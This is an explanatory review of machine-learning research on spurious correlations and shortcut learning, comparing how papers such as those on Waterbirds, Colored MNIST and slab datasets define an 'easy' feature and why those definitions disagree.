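# How research on spurious correlations defines an easy feature, and why the definitions disagree

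## How spurious, shortcut and easy features differ

A neural network that classifies images or texts learns from labelled examples, and in most datasets more than one property of the input correlates with the label. For example, cows mostly stand on grass and camels on sand, so a network can do well at telling them apart by using either the animal or the ground. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) used this case as a thought experiment in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, in which a network that relies on the ground fails on a cow at the beach. Researchers call the link between grass and the label "cow" a spurious correlation, and they call the network's use of it a shortcut. They commonly say networks take shortcuts so often because features like grass are simpler, or easier to learn, than features like the shape of a cow.

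That answer depends on what "easier" means, and papers measure it in different ways. It also combines three claims, some of which can be true while others are false.

In this literature, a feature is a function of the input that can help to predict the label. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) defines it as any function that turns an input x into a single number. The greenness of the lower half of a photograph is one example, but a feature need not be something people have a name for. With two classes, labelled +1 and −1, the sign of the number serves as a guess at the label y. The predictivity of a feature f is the share of examples on which this guess is right, P(y = sign f(x)). The core feature determines the label and is the one the designer wants the network to use. A spurious feature is correlated with the label in the training data, but that correlation need not hold elsewhere.

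### Waterbirds and Colored MNIST

Waterbirds is one of two artificial datasets that the field uses as stock examples. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. Seabirds and waterfowl are labelled "waterbird", and all other species are labelled "landbird". In the training set, 95 per cent of waterbirds appear against an ocean or a lake and 95 per cent of landbirds against forest, and the backgrounds are swapped for the rest. The bird is the core feature, and the background is a spurious feature with a predictivity of 95 per cent.

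Label and background together divide the images into four groups. The background suggests the right label in the majority groups and the wrong one in the minority groups. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images, so errors on it barely affect the average over all images. Researchers therefore report worst-group error, the highest error rate in any single group: Err = max over groups g of P(the model errs | g). A ResNet-50, a standard image network, classified every training image correctly and reached 97.3 per cent average accuracy on test images, but only 60.0 per cent on its worst group.

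Researchers still use Waterbirds, and the gap between average and worst-group accuracy varies a good deal with the model. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) lists 92.9 per cent average accuracy and 88.9 per cent worst-group accuracy for a method called AFR, applied to a CLIP model (one pretrained on captioned pictures). *Mind the Tail* (2026), which studies how to choose small training subsets, reports 52.3 per cent worst-group accuracy for a random subset. A random subset with a better mix of groups reached 63.7 per cent, but a subset of difficult images with the same mix reached only 52.2 per cent.

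Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and 5 to 9 the other, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so that the digit predicts the final label 75 per cent of the time. They coloured each image red or green so that colour agreed with the label on 80 per cent of images in one training set, 90 per cent in another, and 10 per cent at test. A small network trained in the ordinary way on both training sets scored 87.4 per cent in training and 17.1 per cent at test, close to the 10 per cent it would have scored by using colour alone. The same kind of network, shown only grey images, scored 73.0 per cent at test.

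In Colored MNIST, colour predicts the training labels better than the digit does, so a learner that merely minimised its training error would choose colour even if it had no preference for easy features. In Waterbirds, by contrast, the bird always determines the label and the background matches it only 95 per cent of the time, so a network's reliance on the background needs some further explanation.

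The usual proposed explanation for why models rely on easy features is simplicity bias. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) describe this as the tendency of standard training procedures to find simple models, but they note that the exact notion of "simple" had remained vague. Findings also don't carry over smoothly between datasets. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found that the best corrective methods on one benchmark did poorly on another.

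### Three claims about one background

Calling the background in Waterbirds an easy, spurious shortcut makes three different claims. The background is spurious because of the data, the world and the task, since it correlates with the label in this dataset but need not do so elsewhere. It is a shortcut for a particular trained model if that model relies on it and makes errors when it changes. Whether it is easy depends on its relation to a learner, and a feature can be easy even if no model has used it yet.

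Calling a feature spurious is a claim about the data, but it also depends on the intended task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) counts a correlation as spurious when the feature is not relevant to the task as intended. Some of these correlations exist in the world, such as the one between waterbirds and water. Others come from data collection, as when only the waterbird photographs carry a photographer's signature. If the task were to sort the same pictures by habitat, the background would be relevant and the bird would become the spurious feature.

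In statistics "spurious" has a settled meaning: the correlation is not causal. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, examined how far machine-learning papers keep to it. Their search turned up 713 papers. They drew 200 at random, kept the 49 that were relevant, and added 16 much-cited works, for 65 in all. Mostly, they found, authors judge a correlation by what it does in practice, and on one of four grounds:

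- It is irrelevant to the task, which is the assumption behind Waterbirds.
- It will not generalise. Arjovsky and colleagues, for instance, call a correlation spurious when they do not expect it to hold in future as it held in the past.
- A human would not use it. The complaint that networks recognise objects by texture and not by shape is of this kind.
- It does social harm, as when a hiring tool marks down women's résumés.

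The typology is based on two readers' coding of published papers, and Bell and Wang do not claim it is complete. Still, it explains many of the misunderstandings between researchers. The height of the tide and the brightness of the night both depend on the moon, so their correlation is spurious in the statistician's sense, yet it is stable and useful for prediction. Researchers who require a correlation to generalise seldom specify what it must generalise to. If it had to hold under every possible distribution of data, every correlation would be spurious.

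Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, reaches a similar conclusion from the study of language. Suppose that "pizza" and "amazing" both correlate with praise in a set of reviews. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" in "the pizza was amazing" leaves the review positive, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" makes it negative. The correlations alone do not reveal this difference. Eisenstein concludes that nobody can meaningfully define spuriousness without domain knowledge. Ease is not part of this argument, nor is it one of Bell and Wang's four grounds.

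### Shortcuts belong to models

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. In its toy example, the training images show stars at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. A network could classify the images by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position, and all three rules would do equally well on an ordinary test set. A three-layer fully connected network learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance once the shapes moved. According to a footnote, a convolutional network would not take this shortcut, because it applies the same filters everywhere in the image. Position is equally spurious for both networks, but only the fully connected one can use it as a shortcut.

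Size can make the same difference within one family of models. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained simple classifiers of varying size on Waterbirds, giving the minority groups extra weight. A model with 90 random features had a worst-group error of 26.6 per cent. Among models large enough to fit all the training data, the lowest was 42.4 per cent. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that a small model has to use the bird because errors on the heavily weighted minority images would raise its training loss too much, whereas a large model can use the background and memorise the exceptions. Training matters too. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) compared three models with the same architecture and found that DINO relied less than the others on image regions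 outside the object.

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, argue that even for a given model, a feature is a shortcut only in comparison with another feature. They find no unified definition in the field, but three in use: a shortcut is a feature that fails when the data shift, one that lacks a causal link to the label, or one that breaks under tiny adversarial changes to the input. Their own definition applies to pairs of inputs, such as pairs from a Colored MNIST in which the labels follow the digits exactly.

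1. Collect pairs of images that differ in colour but share a digit class. Compute how often the network gives both images the same output, minus how often the two really have the same label.
2. Do the same for pairs that share a colour but differ in digit class.
3. Colour is a shortcut relative to the digit if the score on the different-colour pairs is lower than the score on the same-colour pairs. Half the difference is the shortcut bias.

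A network that uses only colour scores −1 on the different-colour pairs and +1 on the same-colour pairs, which gives a bias of 1. A network that uses the digit scores 0 on both.

A core feature can therefore never be a shortcut. If it differs between two inputs, their labels also differ, so the score cannot fall below zero. If it is the same in both, their labels are the same, so the score cannot rise above zero. This argument requires the core feature to match the label without exception. Because the original Colored MNIST has flipped labels, its digit would count as a core feature only if we treated the label before flipping as the true one.

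Li and colleagues say in prose that a shortcut should be easy to learn, but their inequality measures only mistaken reliance and has no term for ease. The definition is also very broad. They prove that any network with an accuracy above zero and below 100 per cent has some shortcut relative to the core feature, which would include a network whose only problem was too little data.

### Ease without spuriousness, and the reverse

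An easy feature may be the one a network should use. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) includes a flipped Colored MNIST, in which colour has a stable link to the label and the digit does not. Colour is no harder to detect than in the original version, but the designer now wants the network to rely on it.

A spurious feature may be too hard for a network to use, in which case it is not a shortcut. Shah and colleagues trained networks on data with one simple feature and several complex ones, each sufficient to predict every label, and the networks ignored the complex ones entirely. Paren likewise found that Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, struggle to learn long parities (whether a hidden set of bits contains an odd number of ones) even when the parity always gives the answer. If a scanner stamped every X-ray of a sick patient with a speckle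 whose only regularity was a parity over forty scattered pixels, the speckle would be spurious on any of Bell and Wang's first three grounds, but a network might well never find it.

A model's preference for simplicity can cause harm even when no feature is spurious. According to *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022), it can lower performance on some groups in balanced data with no obvious shortcut, merely because one group is more complex for the model than another.

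It is harder to show whether a model will rely on a spurious feature that is not the easier one. Colored MNIST gives a reason to expect it, since a learner that found colour and digit equally easy would still prefer colour because it is more predictive. Steinmann and colleagues also allow that shortcuts can arise without being easier. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) offers a more direct observation, from tracking how quickly a network learned various labels on Waterbirds. The network learned one version of the shortcut label faster than the true label and another version more slowly. The paper attributes this to the large majority of landbirds, which had become a further shortcut. (If 56 images are 5 per cent of the waterbirds, there are only about 1,100 waterbirds, and answering "landbird" every time is right for more than three quarters of the training set.) The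 result may reflect the difficulty of measuring ease by speed more than it shows that shortcuts can be hard to learn.

### Five meanings of "easy"

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, observed that authors use "spurious", "shortcut" and "easier" interchangeably but have drastically different notions of what makes a feature easy. Their own paper also mixes the terms when it introduces the spurious feature in its dataset of Boolean functions as the one with the smaller complexity. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, note that "spurious" and "shortcut" are largely synonyms, except that "shortcut" often refers to features a model easily latches onto. If "shortcut" is used that way, saying that networks take shortcuts because shortcuts are easy is true by definition and explains nothing.

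*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) calls it unclear what makes a feature, such as a boat or the water behind it, easy or difficult in natural data. In October 2026 Paren still found no consensus on what "simple" means, and listed more than half a dozen rival definitions. Paren also suggested that the measures are probably correlated outside specially constructed cases, since each reflects how much information it takes to describe a function. If that is right, the disagreement is mostly harmless, but otherwise two papers can both report that networks prefer easy features and mean different features.

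Five definitions cover most of the experiments:

- Shah and colleagues count the straight pieces that a decision boundary needs in order to get the best possible accuracy out of the feature.
- In their 2020 paper, Sagawa and colleagues compare the noise in the spurious feature with the noise in the core feature, the less noisy one being the easier to use.
- Qiu and colleagues write features as Boolean functions and rank them by degree, the largest number of input bits that any one term multiplies together.
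- Hermann and colleagues look at how strongly the input expresses a feature, for example how many pixels it covers, and keep this "availability" separate from predictivity.
- Other researchers take a particular model and call easy whatever that model learns readily.

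## Simple as needing few straight pieces in the decision boundary

By 2020, a popular explanation of why large neural networks do well on new data was that training favours simple models. Shah and colleagues objected that "simple" was vague, and that the settings in which theorists had studied the idea could not explain why real networks are brittle. For instance, when a straight line can separate the data, a linear network trained in the standard way learns the line farthest from the nearest examples. Such a classifier should withstand small changes to its input, but image classifiers often do not.

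Shah and colleagues measure a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces that a piecewise linear classifier needs to reach the best accuracy the feature allows. Fewer pieces mean a simpler feature. Their motivating example is a classifier that separates white swans from bears. A rule based only on colour needs a nearly straight boundary between the classes and gets only polar bears wrong. A rule based on shape can be almost perfect, but its boundary bends much more.

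### Lines and slabs

The count is easiest to see when the feature is a single number x. A classifier is then a graph over the number line, and it predicts +1 where the graph lies above zero and −1 where it lies below. If the graph consists of straight segments, each segment can cross zero only once, so every switch of class along the line costs one segment. Shah and colleagues built their data from three kinds of block:

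- **Linear.** Positive examples lie between 0.1 and 1, negative ones between −1 and −0.1. One sloping line through zero classifies them all, so the count is 1.
- **Noisy linear.** A fraction p of the examples falls between −0.1 and 0.1 instead, whatever their label. No classifier can do better than guess there, so the best possible accuracy is 1 − p/2, or 95 per cent when p is 0.1. A single line still achieves that, and the count is still 1.
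- **k-slab.** The classes alternate over k separate intervals. In a 3-slab the negatives sit in the middle with positives on both sides, and a V-shaped graph of two pieces separates them. In general k intervals mean k − 1 switches, so a 5-slab needs four pieces and a 7-slab six. The best possible accuracy is 100 per cent.

By default, all blocks span the same range, and neighbouring intervals are 0.2 apart in both the linear block and the slabs, so the slabs don't have the disadvantage of a smaller gap between classes. Shah and colleagues deliberately kept k small because gradient-based training is known to fail on features of this type when k is large. It learns 5-slabs and 7-slabs quickly when no simpler feature is available.

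The number of pieces doesn't depend on noise, so a noisy linear feature is simpler than a 7-slab even though it is less predictive. Researchers can therefore pit a simpler feature against a more predictive one.

The synthetic datasets each combine 50 blocks, one per coordinate. LMS-5 has one linear block and 49 5-slabs, and MS-(5,7) has one 5-slab and 49 7-slabs. In both, any single block is enough to predict every label. Shah and colleagues then rotated the data randomly so that a network could not benefit from the blocks being aligned with the coordinate axes.

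### Shuffling one feature at a time

To find out which features a trained network uses, Shah and colleagues replaced a feature's value in each test example with the value from another example drawn at random. This keeps the feature's spread of values but removes its link to the label. The network depended on the feature if accuracy drops to 0.5, which is chance for two equally common classes, and did not use it if accuracy stays the same. They also ran this check on the network's raw scores, which is stricter because a network's confidence can fall without changing its predictions.

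On LMS-5 and MS-(5,7), they trained fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks with one or two layers each. They measured how well each network's scores ranked positive examples above negative ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. With the simplest feature shuffled, every network scored between 0.49 and 0.51. With all 49 complex features shuffled, every network scored 1.00, and in the networks whose raw scores they plotted, those scores barely changed. Increasing the number of complex features did not make the networks use them. A network with 2,000 hidden units, given one linear feature and 249 slabs, still used only the linear feature. The networks had enough data and capacity to learn the slabs, since they reached 100 per cent on them once the simple feature was removed.

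MS-(5,7) is better evidence than LMS-5 that the number of pieces matters. In LMS-5, only the linear feature correlates linearly with the label, because a slab feature is symmetric about zero and has the same average in both classes. A bias towards linear correlation would therefore give the same result as a bias towards few pieces. In MS-(5,7), no feature correlates linearly with the label, and Shah and colleagues also matched the variance of the two classes within each slab feature. The networks still relied on the 5-slab feature. When every feature was a 5-slab, separately trained networks relied on different ones, as one would expect if piece count determines which feature a network uses and all the features have the same count.

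The pattern persisted under changes of activation function and optimiser, dropout (switching off random units during training), stronger penalties on large weights, and starting weights scaled up or down tenfold. It weakened when Shah and colleagues began training from networks that already used 7-slabs, blended in varying proportions with random weights. When random weights made up at least half the blend, training on data with a linear feature left the network using only that feature. Even with no random weights in the blend, the network came to use the linear feature as well as the slabs.

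Relying on one feature also makes a network easy to fool. A classifier that averaged the evidence from all 50 features would be harder to fool, because an attacker would have to alter many of them at once. Shah and colleagues found a single small perturbation that flipped the predictions on most LMS-5 inputs, and 99.6 per cent of it fell on the linear feature.

### Digits stacked on vehicles

For an image version, Shah and colleagues stacked an MNIST digit on a photograph from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. One class had a zero above a car, and the other had a one above a truck. They trained four standard image networks on 50,000 such pairs. Shuffling the digits lowered the ranking score to between 0.50 and 0.52, while shuffling the vehicles left it at 1.00, even though GoogLeNet, one of the four networks, could reach 95.4 per cent accuracy from the vehicles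 alone. Other digits and CIFAR classes gave the same result.

The gap between 95.4 and 100 per cent matters a little because it makes the digit the more predictive half in practice, as well as the supposedly simpler one. A learner with no bias towards simplicity might therefore also rely more on the digit. But the gap would not explain why the networks ignored the vehicles completely.

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) found the same result with a four-layer network trained on the same data. Swapping the digits at test while keeping the labels raised the error to nearly 100 per cent, whereas swapping the vehicles changed nothing. Muon, a newer optimiser that gives relatively more weight to less prominent features, did not help. Repeatedly training the network from scratch did help, with each round blocked from using the three strongest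 input directions in every weight matrix of the earlier rounds. In late rounds, swapping the vehicles caused errors above 70 per cent. However, the method also raised the error on ordinary validation images, and on larger image classifiers it did hardly better than an ensemble of ordinary networks.

### A proof for one hidden layer

Shah and colleagues also proved that the bias must appear in a small case. Each example has d coordinates. One equals the label, +1 or −1. Another is a 3-slab, which is 0 for negative examples and +1 or −1 at random for positive ones. The remaining d − 2 are noise. The network has a single hidden layer of ReLU units, which output their weighted input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Its output weights are fixed, and its other weights start small and random. Training uses gradient descent on large batches with the hinge loss, a standard penalty for examples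 on the wrong side of the boundary or close to it. The proof requires at least on the order of d² training examples and allows the number of hidden units to grow almost as fast as d².

Under these conditions, and with high probability, the network has a very small test error after a constant number of steps. By then its weights on the linear coordinate are roughly √d times as large as those on the slab, and the slab weights have hardly moved from their initial values.

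This happens because, in the first training step, gradient descent changes each weight according to how well its coordinate lines up with the label, averaged over the examples that activate the unit. The linear coordinate always lines up. In the slab coordinate, the positive examples at +1 and −1 nearly cancel, so the weight barely changes. After a few steps the linear coordinate has removed most of the error, leaving little to drive further learning.

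The proof compares a linear feature only with a 3-slab one, so it does not establish that a network must learn a 5-slab feature rather than a 7-slab one. Gradient descent may also not be the whole cause of the bias toward simple features. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) cites a calculation by Chiang and colleagues on an example from Shah and colleagues, in which the simple solution occupies a volume of weight space six orders of magnitude larger than the complex one does. If so, even a random search through possible weights would nearly always find the simple solution first.

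### When the simple feature is wrong one time in twenty

In the experiments so far, a network could ignore the complex features without losing accuracy on ordinary test data. Shah and colleagues next tested a case where ignoring them would lower accuracy. They combined one noisy linear feature, which predicted the label correctly 95 per cent of the time, with 49 fully predictive 7-slabs, and drew 40,000 training examples. They trained six fully connected networks, with one or two hidden layers of 100, 200 or 300 units, by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights after each small batch of examples. For each network they tried 180 combinations of learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight penalty, allowed up to ten million updates, and kept the version that did best on held-out data.

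Test accuracy was between 94.0 and 94.9 per cent, the accuracy achievable with the noisy feature alone. Shuffling that feature reduced accuracy to just under 50 per cent. The same kinds of network scored about 100 per cent when trained on the slabs without it. Adding a simpler but less predictive feature therefore lowered accuracy by about five points on data like the training data.

Training accuracy was much higher, between 98.4 and 99.9 per cent. About 4,000 of the training examples lay in the zone where the linear feature gives no information, and a straight cut misclassifies about half of those. The network with one layer of 200 units misclassified only about 80 training examples in total. It must have memorised most of the exceptions individually, although using any one of the 49 slabs would have classified them all correctly and generalised to new data. Sagawa and colleagues suspected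 that large models do much the same on Waterbirds.

Waterbirds pairs its two features in the same proportions, yet the ResNet-50 that Sagawa and colleagues trained classified more than half of its worst group correctly. A network that used only the background would have scored close to zero on that group. The finding that networks rely totally on the simplest feature therefore applies to slabs and stacked images, and does not fully carry over even to Waterbirds, another artificial dataset.

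The amount of training data should matter too. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as compression, where a learner must encode both its rule and every label the rule fails to predict. The second part grows with the data, so with enough data a complex feature that makes fewer errors gives a shorter total encoding, even though the feature itself takes longer to describe. They found that networks on a partly synthetic benchmark switched features along the same path as an ideal compressor. By a rough count, though, the networks of Shah and colleagues were later to switch than an ideal compressor would be. Under the linear rule, the labels of the 4,000 uninformative examples take about one bit each, or about 4,000 bits in total. A 7-slab rule takes perhaps several hundred bits to describe, since it needs only a direction in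 50-dimensional space and six cut points.

Shah and colleagues ran the noisy experiment only with SGD, and the choice of optimiser seems to matter here. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares SGD with Adam, an optimiser that scales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. On overlapping clusters of points modelled on the slabs, plain gradient descent learned a straight boundary, while Adam learned a bent one closer to the best possible. For networks trained on stacked images of digits and vehicles in which the digit matched the label only 95 per cent of the time, worst-group accuracy was 0.8 per cent with SGD and 14.2 per cent with Adam. With the digit blacked out, it was 1.7 and 20.6 per cent.

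This need not contradict the earlier finding that the optimiser was irrelevant. In those tests the simple feature was never wrong, so an optimiser had no errors left from which to learn anything else. And 14.2 per cent is still far below chance, so Adam weakened the reliance on the digit without ending it. (Both figures describe what a network's output relies on; its inner layers may hold more of the core feature than the output uses.)

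### Few directions instead of few pieces

The shuffling test requires a researcher to know beforehand where each feature sits. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, removed that requirement by defining simplicity through the trained model. A model f shows their kind of simplicity bias if three conditions hold:

1. There is a projection P that keeps only a few of the d dimensions of the input.
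2. The model's output depends almost entirely on what P keeps. If one takes that part from an input x₁ and everything else from another input x₂, the output is nearly the same as for x₁ alone: f(Px₁ + P⊥x₂) ≈ f(x₁), where P⊥ stands for everything P discards.
3. A new model trained only on the discarded part still reaches high accuracy.

The third condition matters because ignoring useless dimensions would be no bias at all.

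Their theorem covers far more datasets than the one with a single 3-slab. The coordinates can follow almost any bounded distributions, as long as they are independent given the label. Exactly one coordinate must separate the classes with a straight cut and a wide enough gap, and at least one other must separate them with a bent boundary. If training converges and some technical conditions hold, an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer ends up depending only on the linear coordinate, however many others there are.

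Morwani and colleagues then looked for the effect in photographs. They passed images through a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and trained a small network on the 2,048 numbers it produced for each image. They took P from the strongest directions in the small network's first layer. Imagenette, in the table, is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Dataset | Directions kept by P | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy with everything else shuffled (%) | Accuracy with those directions shuffled (%) |
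|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 3 | 91.9 | 91.5 | 62.5 |
| Imagenette | 10 | 79.5 | 75.9 | 9.3 |
| MNIST-CIFAR | 1 | 99.7 | 94.2 | 55.2 |

On Waterbirds, three directions out of 2,048 accounted for nearly all of the decision. The 62.5 per cent figure is about chance, since landbirds greatly outnumber waterbirds. However, the directions come from a network already trained to recognise objects, and they could encode the bird, the background or both. The result shows that the model used little of what was available to it, but not that it relied on the background or that the background was simpler.

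The two definitions can also contradict each other. A network that relies only on one 7-slab depends on a single direction, which is as simple as a model can be for Morwani and colleagues, but its decision boundary needs six straight pieces. Yunis proposes a definition related to the low-dimensional one, in which the bias towards simplicity is the tendency of weight matrices to concentrate in a few strong directions during training. This also describes a network and its training, whereas the piece count describes a feature.

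Most of these proofs assume that a straight boundary can separate the data. *On the Effective Number of Linear Regions in Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks* (Safran, Vardi and Lee, 2022) drops that assumption for inputs that are a single number, and its theorem comes closest to a statement about the number of straight pieces. If a small network with r units could have produced the labels, then a much wider network will, with high probability, fit the training data with a number of straight pieces at most proportional to r, and this limit does not rise as the network gets wider.

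Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, extended the theory to inputs of many dimensions. They showed that when the starting weights are tiny, the units that come to matter line up early in training along a few directions, which depend on the data and not on the number of units. They then considered data in four clusters, with positives at both ends of one axis and negatives at both ends of another, so no single straight cut separates the classes. On this data, the network eventually keeps only the four cluster directions. This last result depends on an assumption about how a four-unit network behaves, which they checked by experiment but did not prove.

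They also tested a ten-class version of the stacked images, where each digit always appeared with the same CIFAR class in training. After training, they broke this pairing and fitted a simple classifier to the network's last layer to measure how much information about the photographs remained there. Accuracy peaked at about 45 per cent, compared with roughly 90 per cent for the same network trained on photographs alone. With light regularisation, accuracy fell by about eight points between epochs 64 and 256. Without regularisation it did not fall, but the classifier needed much larger weights.

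### Counting pieces on real images

Nobody in this line of work has counted the straight pieces needed to classify a digit or a truck. Shah and colleagues match the MNIST half to the linear block and the CIFAR half to the slabs by analogy. Morwani and colleagues remark that earlier studies avoided the problem of defining a feature by building datasets in which simplicity is intuitively easy to argue. Shah and colleagues' analogy has some support for the digits. In the network Yunis trained, the two strongest directions in the first layer were plainly digit detectors, so one or two straight cuts through the pixels do much to separate the digits. There is no comparable evidence for the vehicles. Qiu and colleagues use the same digits and vehicles but rank features by the degree of a Boolean function. The dataset fits both definitions equally well, so it doesn't help in choosing between them.

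Some researchers measure simplicity without counting the pieces of the boundary. Vasudeva and colleagues measured how often a network agreed with a purely linear model on digits that carried a coloured patch in one corner. A network trained with SGD agreed on 95.5 per cent of the test images, and one trained with Adam on 84 per cent. When the patch colours were the wrong way round, their accuracies were 66.6 and 86 per cent, so the network with the straighter boundary also relied more on the patch. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, object that measures based on straight boundaries or low-dimensional projections need carefully controlled datasets. For large image models, they propose comparing how strongly the output reacts to coarse and to fine detail in a picture. This works on ordinary photographs, but it ranks models rather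 than features, so it cannot be used to decide whether grass is simpler than a cow.

A deeper problem is that the count depends on the coordinates used to describe the input. Paren defines a feature as any function that turns an image into a number, so the output of a perfect cow detector is a feature. A single threshold on that number separates cows from camels, which gives it a piece count of 1, the same as the greenness of the grass. The definition can rank features only if someone first fixes what counts as a raw coordinate, as the designers of the slab datasets did. The random rotation hides those coordinates from the network, but each feature still lies along one straight direction, at right angles to all the others. Pixels provide no such directions, since a cow can appear anywhere in the frame and at any size. Even where the directions are known, the count can mislead. *Geometric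 Inductive Biases of Deep Networks* (2024) describes networks that learned a non-linear feature instead of a perfectly predictive linear one, because the linear feature lay in a direction to which the architecture was insensitive.

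## Easy as carrying little noise

Shah and colleagues' piece count ignores noise, so it cannot rank two features that each need only one straight cut. Sagawa and colleagues built a model in which the core and spurious features are both linear, and one is harder to read than the other only because it is noisier. Later papers treat that noise as a measure of ease, but Sagawa and colleagues introduced it to explain why a larger model can do worse on minority groups.

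### Two signals of the same size

Each example has a label y and a spurious attribute a, both equal to +1 or −1. In majority examples a equals y, and in minority examples it equals −y. The classifier sees neither of them directly. It receives d core coordinates, each equal to y plus Gaussian noise of variance σ²_core, and d spurious coordinates, each equal to a plus Gaussian noise of variance σ²_spu. Both signals have size 1, so the two variances alone determine how clearly the coordinates reveal y and a. The spurious-core information ratio compares them:

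r = σ²_core / σ²_spu

A high ratio means the spurious coordinates reveal a more clearly than the core coordinates reveal y. The share of majority examples separately determines how well a predicts y. The standard simulation has 3,000 training examples and 100 coordinates of each kind. The core variance is 100 and the spurious variance is 1, so the ratio is 100. The majority share is 0.9, which leaves 300 minority examples.

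### Worst-group error as models grow

Sagawa and colleagues compared models of different sizes on this simulation, on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The CelebA task is to tell blond hair from other hair. Gender is the spurious attribute, and blond men are the smallest group. For CelebA, they increased the width of a ResNet10, a small image network, from 1 to 96. For the simulation and Waterbirds, they used logistic regression on an increasing number of random features, which are fixed random combinations of the inputs with negative values set to zero.

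The main experiments used a reweighted training loss, in which each example's loss was divided by its group's share of the data so that all four groups counted equally. Models were also trained without these weights. The table gives worst-group test error. "Large" models are overparameterised, meaning that they are well above the size at which a model fits every training example.

| Data | Best small model, reweighted (%) | Large models, reweighted (%) | Plain training, any size (%) |
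|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6 | above 60 | above 50 |
| Waterbirds | 26.6 | 42.4 or more | about 44 |
| Simulation | 28.5 | about 55 | above 48 |

Average error fell as the models got larger in all three cases. The large models also made no errors on the minority examples in their training data, so they must have memorised them.

The simulation let them check that the spurious feature was responsible. When they either replaced the spurious signal with pure noise or made majority and minority equally common, a large model had the lowest worst-group error. When they varied the ratio by changing the spurious variance, small models did better than large ones only at ratios of 1 or more.

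The last column of the table shows a limit to this finding. Greater size worsened worst-group error when the training loss gave extra weight to the minority, but under plain training the error was high at every size. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) also found consistently poor accuracy on minority groups under plain training, especially when the spurious feature was simple, such as background brightness or watermark opacity.

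More recent evidence on model size is less negative than the 2020 result. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) tested image-and-text models on UrbanCars, where the task is to tell city cars from country cars and both the background and a nearby object are spurious attributes. The rank correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 on images where both attributes matched the label and 0.16 where both conflicted with it. Larger models therefore did no worse on the hardest images, but size helped much less there. The amount of training data correlated with accuracy in every group. The models came from several families, so other differences between them may account for part of the pattern.

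### Counting the points to memorise

To explain their result, Sagawa and colleagues analysed a simpler version of the model with one core number, one spurious number and N further coordinates of pure noise. A larger N gives the classifier more room to memorise. The argument has four steps:

1. When N is large, many settings of the weights classify every training example correctly. Logistic regression without a weight penalty converges to the direction of the smallest-norm solution, meaning the smallest weights that put every example on the right side of the boundary by a fixed margin. Reweighting the groups does not change which solution this is.
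2. The classifier can correct a single example by adding a multiple of that example's noise vector to its weights. In high dimensions the noise vectors of different examples are nearly at right angles, so this changes the score of that example and hardly any other.
3. Each correction makes the weights larger. If σ²_noise is the squared length of a typical noise vector, shifting one score by s adds about s²/σ²_noise to the squared norm. Because the vectors are nearly at right angles, the costs simply add up.
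4. The smallest-norm solution therefore tends to rely on the feature that leaves the fewest examples to memorise.

Two propositions relate a classifier's norm to the number of examples it has to memorise. A classifier that uses only the spurious feature has to memorise the minority examples. By Proposition 1, one such classifier has a squared norm of at most γ₁² + γ₂·n_min/σ²_noise, where n_min is the number of minority examples and the γs are constants. A classifier that uses only the core feature has to memorise every example that noise has pushed to the wrong side, whichever group it belongs to. By Proposition 2, its squared norm is at least γ₃·n/σ²_noise, which grows with the size n of the whole training set rather than with n_min.

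In the standard simulation, a model that relies on the spurious feature has 300 examples left to memorise. Relying on the core feature leaves about 476, because it points to the wrong label for about 16 per cent of all examples.

Theorem 1 extends the argument to classifiers that mix the two features. Suppose the minority is rare enough, the core feature is noisy enough and the spurious feature is nearly free of noise. Then, with high probability, every sufficiently large model has a worst-group error of at least two thirds, which is worse than guessing. Under similar conditions, a reweighted model with no noise coordinates and unlimited data has a worst-group error below one quarter.

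The theorem assumes an extreme imbalance, with at most one training example in 2,001 belonging to the minority. The minority in Waterbirds is about a hundred times more common. The theorem also requires at least 100 minority examples, so the training set needs more than 200,000 examples. The theorem proves that memorisation can cause the effect, but not that it does so in Waterbirds.

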